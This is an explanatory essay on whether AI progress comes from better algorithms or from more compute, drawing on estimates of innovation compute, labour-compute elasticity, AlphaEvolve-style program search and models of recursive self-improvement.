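In late 2024, news reports claimed that AI companies were no longer getting enough benefit from larger training runs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its disappointing reception seemed to support those claims, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the newsletter Transformer. GPT-5, released that August, was clearly stronger, although Epoch AI says it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

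If training compute alone determined performance, GPT-5 would have been much weaker than xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and used about five times as much compute. Ho's review describes their performance as similar. If that fivefold saving were one month's progress and repeated every month, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. Ho treats this as an example of how such comparisons go wrong, since two companies can differ in efficiency for reasons unrelated to one month of progress.

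The two OpenAI models are better evidence because they came from the same company six months apart. Comparing them shows that better training methods and data can outweigh a reduction in training compute. But by these figures, training GPT-5 still took about 10^26 FLOP, far more than any developer could afford a few years earlier. GPT-5 also reasons before answering, which takes extra compute each time someone uses it.

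Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned partly from the outputs of GPT-4.5, which was itself disappointing. If so, the compute used to train GPT-4.5 also helped to train o3, a better model, but isn't counted in o3's total.

AI progress does not seem to have come from ideas alone. Ho and colleagues found no convincing evidence in 2024 that modern methods could give small training runs the abilities of the largest models, and nanochat's $73 training run matched the performance of GPT-2, not GPT-5. To measure the contributions of ideas and scale properly, a developer would have to train one model with GPT-5's methods and GPT-4.5's compute, and another with GPT-4.5's methods and GPT-5's compute. Fichte and colleagues made a similar comparison by running new SAT solvers on old computers and old solvers on new ones. Only OpenAI has the methods and data to do this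 with its models, and each run would cost about as much as a new flagship model.

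## Does finding new algorithms itself require more compute?

Finding a better way to train AI usually takes compute, because researchers have to train models to see whether an idea works. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations behind two leading open models with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, but the benefits of some ideas appear only in much larger tests. If discovery depends on large experiments, some of the progress that people credit to ideas also depends on compute.

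Researchers looking for new algorithms can use compute to test an idea on a large model, to try many ideas when most of them fail, or to run a program that searches for better algorithms.

### Ideas that need a large test

Small experiments can make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI.

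Small experiments can also make a good idea look unimportant. Switching to Chinchilla's rule, for example, gives an estimated gain of only 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, which a team with a small budget could easily miss. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was easier to spot because it was already large in very small training runs.

### How much compute past innovations used

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. The table gives some examples.

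| Innovation | Purpose | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splitting text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | comparing tokens directly | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | rescaling numbers with a simpler formula | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | comparing tokens with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
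| ZeRO | spreading a large model over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

The experiments behind the Transformer took less than a ten-millionth of the compute later used to train Grok 4. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute. Many of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can test them with a few training steps, though the tests may need many chips.

Barnett examined whether legal limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. About half the innovations he studied would have been possible if no project could use more compute than GPT-2's training run, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

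Among innovations whose experiments used more than a negligible amount of compute, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on these experiments roughly doubled each year. But the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so published experiments have become smaller relative to the largest models.

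These figures measure how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed, since teams with larger computers tended to run larger experiments. But the figures leave out failed attempts, later tests on larger models and everything that companies kept secret, so finding new algorithms could take much more compute than the published experiments used.

### The cost of trying many ideas

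*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. The paper cites similar estimates for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models. The usual training figures leave out this other compute, although the final models depend on what researchers learned from it.

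Trying ideas also takes a lot of human time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each. The research nonprofit METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 of labour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. At this rate, the whole 33-fold speed-up would have taken about 5,600 hours and cost about $880,000, though METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain.

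### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

A team that is short of compute might design its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

The elasticity also determines how much extra researchers help when compute stays fixed. Let K be compute and L be research labour, both measured relative to their starting amounts. If the two are equally important at the start, a standard formula for total research effort is

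(½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows what happens if the price of compute halves, and if AI systems increase research labour 1,000-fold while the amount of compute stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Compute per researcher after its price halves | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 6 times as much | about 330 times as much |
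| 1 | twice as much | about 32 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | just under twice as much |
| 0 | the same | the same |

Adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1, but without limit when it is above 1. In the third row, where it is below 1, even a billion times the labour could not double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared changes in each company's ratio of compute to staff with changes in the relative prices of the two. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

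Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, to allow for the possibility that researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. They replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments the company could run with it at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

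The two estimates differ because compute became cheaper relative to wages while large experiments became more expensive. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If research depends on raw compute, they were shifting from staff to compute as it became cheaper. But if it depends on large experiments, they were spending more on an input whose price was rising, which suggests that staff could not replace it.

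The data are too weak to decide between these explanations. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments never changed in their data. They warn that if the true ratio changed a lot over time, the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

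In Barnett's figures, published experiments have grown, but more slowly than the largest training runs, so the answer may lie between the two models. Cunningham and colleagues propose testing this directly by giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress, but note that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

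### How AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms

Companies can also use compute to run a program that looks for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that does this with language models. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it, and a second program, called an evaluator, that scores solutions.

AlphaEvolve gives Google's Gemini models some of the best programs found so far and asks for improved versions. A small, fast model produces many suggestions, and a larger one produces fewer but better ones. The evaluator runs and scores each new program. AlphaEvolve stores the results and chooses which programs to build on next. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

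The table shows some of the results that Google DeepMind reported.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Scheduling work in Google's data centres | recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources |
| Multiplying large matrices when training Gemini | 23% faster, which cuts total training time by 1% |
| Running FlashAttention on GPUs | up to 32.5% faster |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the 1969 method it improved on |
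| More than 50 open problems in mathematics | matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20% |

In the second row, a 23% speed-up of one calculation cuts training time by only 1%, so the calculation must have originally taken about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that 5%.

The 4 × 4 result slightly improves a basic operation. The usual method takes 64 multiplications, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. A program can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, divide each block the same way, and save a little at every level. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this gives seven levels and about 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, although extra additions and memory use could cancel the benefit.

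Anyone can check a matrix method by multiplying out its formulas. Other versions have appeared in papers including *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026). Google's figures for its data centres and for training Gemini are harder to verify, because outsiders cannot run the same tests.

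### Cheaper searches and graph problems

Other researchers have built similar systems that anyone can use. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system with about 400 lines of code that used the language model Claude Fable 5.1 to break ten records for packing circles tightly, at a cost of $27.72. Packomania, a website that keeps such records, checked and accepted the results.

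That price does not include the compute Anthropic used to train the model, so a cheap search can still depend on an expensive training run, as distillation does.

These searches also depend on human work. Google DeepMind says it could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out how to state their goals and score the results so that the system would find valid solutions.

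*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) used AlphaEvolve to study the limits of fast algorithms for the maximum cut problem, which is to split a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The researchers needed unusual graphs with large cuts, but finding a graph's largest cut can take exponential time, so they had AlphaEvolve propose a set of vertices along with each graph. The evaluator then only had to check the proposed solution. The resulting limits depend on an unproved conjecture.

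*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied an open version of the method to a problem close to subgraph isomorphism. The goal is to place as many ones as possible in a table without creating an all-ones table of a given smaller size from some of its rows and columns. If rows and columns are vertices and ones are edges, this means adding as many edges as possible without creating a forbidden subgraph.

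Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a graph can be before it must contain a clique or a group with no edges. It also reports that a logistics company improved its delivery routes by 10.4% over an already optimised system. The business results come from Google and its customers.

None of these projects produced a new general solver for subgraph isomorphism. The method could be used to look for one, since an evaluator can easily measure how quickly a solver finds the right answers. But a search that rewards speed on a fixed set of graphs might produce a program that is fast only on similar graphs.

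### Could AI improve itself without more chips?

AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of the models it runs on. Some people expect this feedback to become much stronger once AI systems can do most AI research. Better AI would find better training methods, which would produce still better AI, perhaps without any new chips.

Whether progress would speed up depends on how much extra research effort improves algorithms as ideas become harder to find. If doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles the efficiency of AI training, each round of improvement could come faster than the last. Epoch AI reports estimates both above and below this threshold.

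The feedback could weaken if AI researchers have too little compute to test their ideas, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. Scale-dependent improvements are another obstacle because they deliver their full benefit only when training compute grows.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second obstacle with a deliberately extreme model. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the amount of training compute. Capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to a million, adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

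However, developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only if compute stayed fixed. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could look for different improvements, such as better training data or practice environments. They might also find a design that makes far better use of those chips.

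Anson Ho thinks such discoveries are probably hard to make, since people would otherwise have made more of them already. In his review for Epoch AI, he concludes that limited compute makes runaway improvement less likely but doesn't rule it out. He estimates roughly a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

Some models of this feedback omit these limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines when AI can replace human research labour but explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

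### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up without more human researchers or more chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Their condition is

return to research × research gain per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1.

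They set the first factor at 1, because training efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set the last at 6.5, the number of points a model gains when training compute grows by a factor of about 2.72, and assumed that better algorithms help just as much. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

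To compare this with actual progress, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to productivity may have been close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably further below the threshold.

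The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. If better algorithms help only half as much when compute stays fixed, the original threshold doubles to about 30%.

The feedback seems to be getting stronger, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Anthropic reported that one of its models made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

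These figures are self-reported, and the spending figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much more they discover. The figures also show that research labour is starting to depend on compute. An AI system doing research needs chips for its own reasoning as well as for its experiments, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between the two.

METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun are less encouraging about what AI can do alone. Six AI models started from a highly optimised version of the program, with up to $10,000 each to spend. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. Human work continued to produce improvements for longer. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can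 easily reach.

This was one small, well-studied task, so the agents may do better where easy improvements remain. In a METR note (2026), two members of Cunningham's team write that they do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
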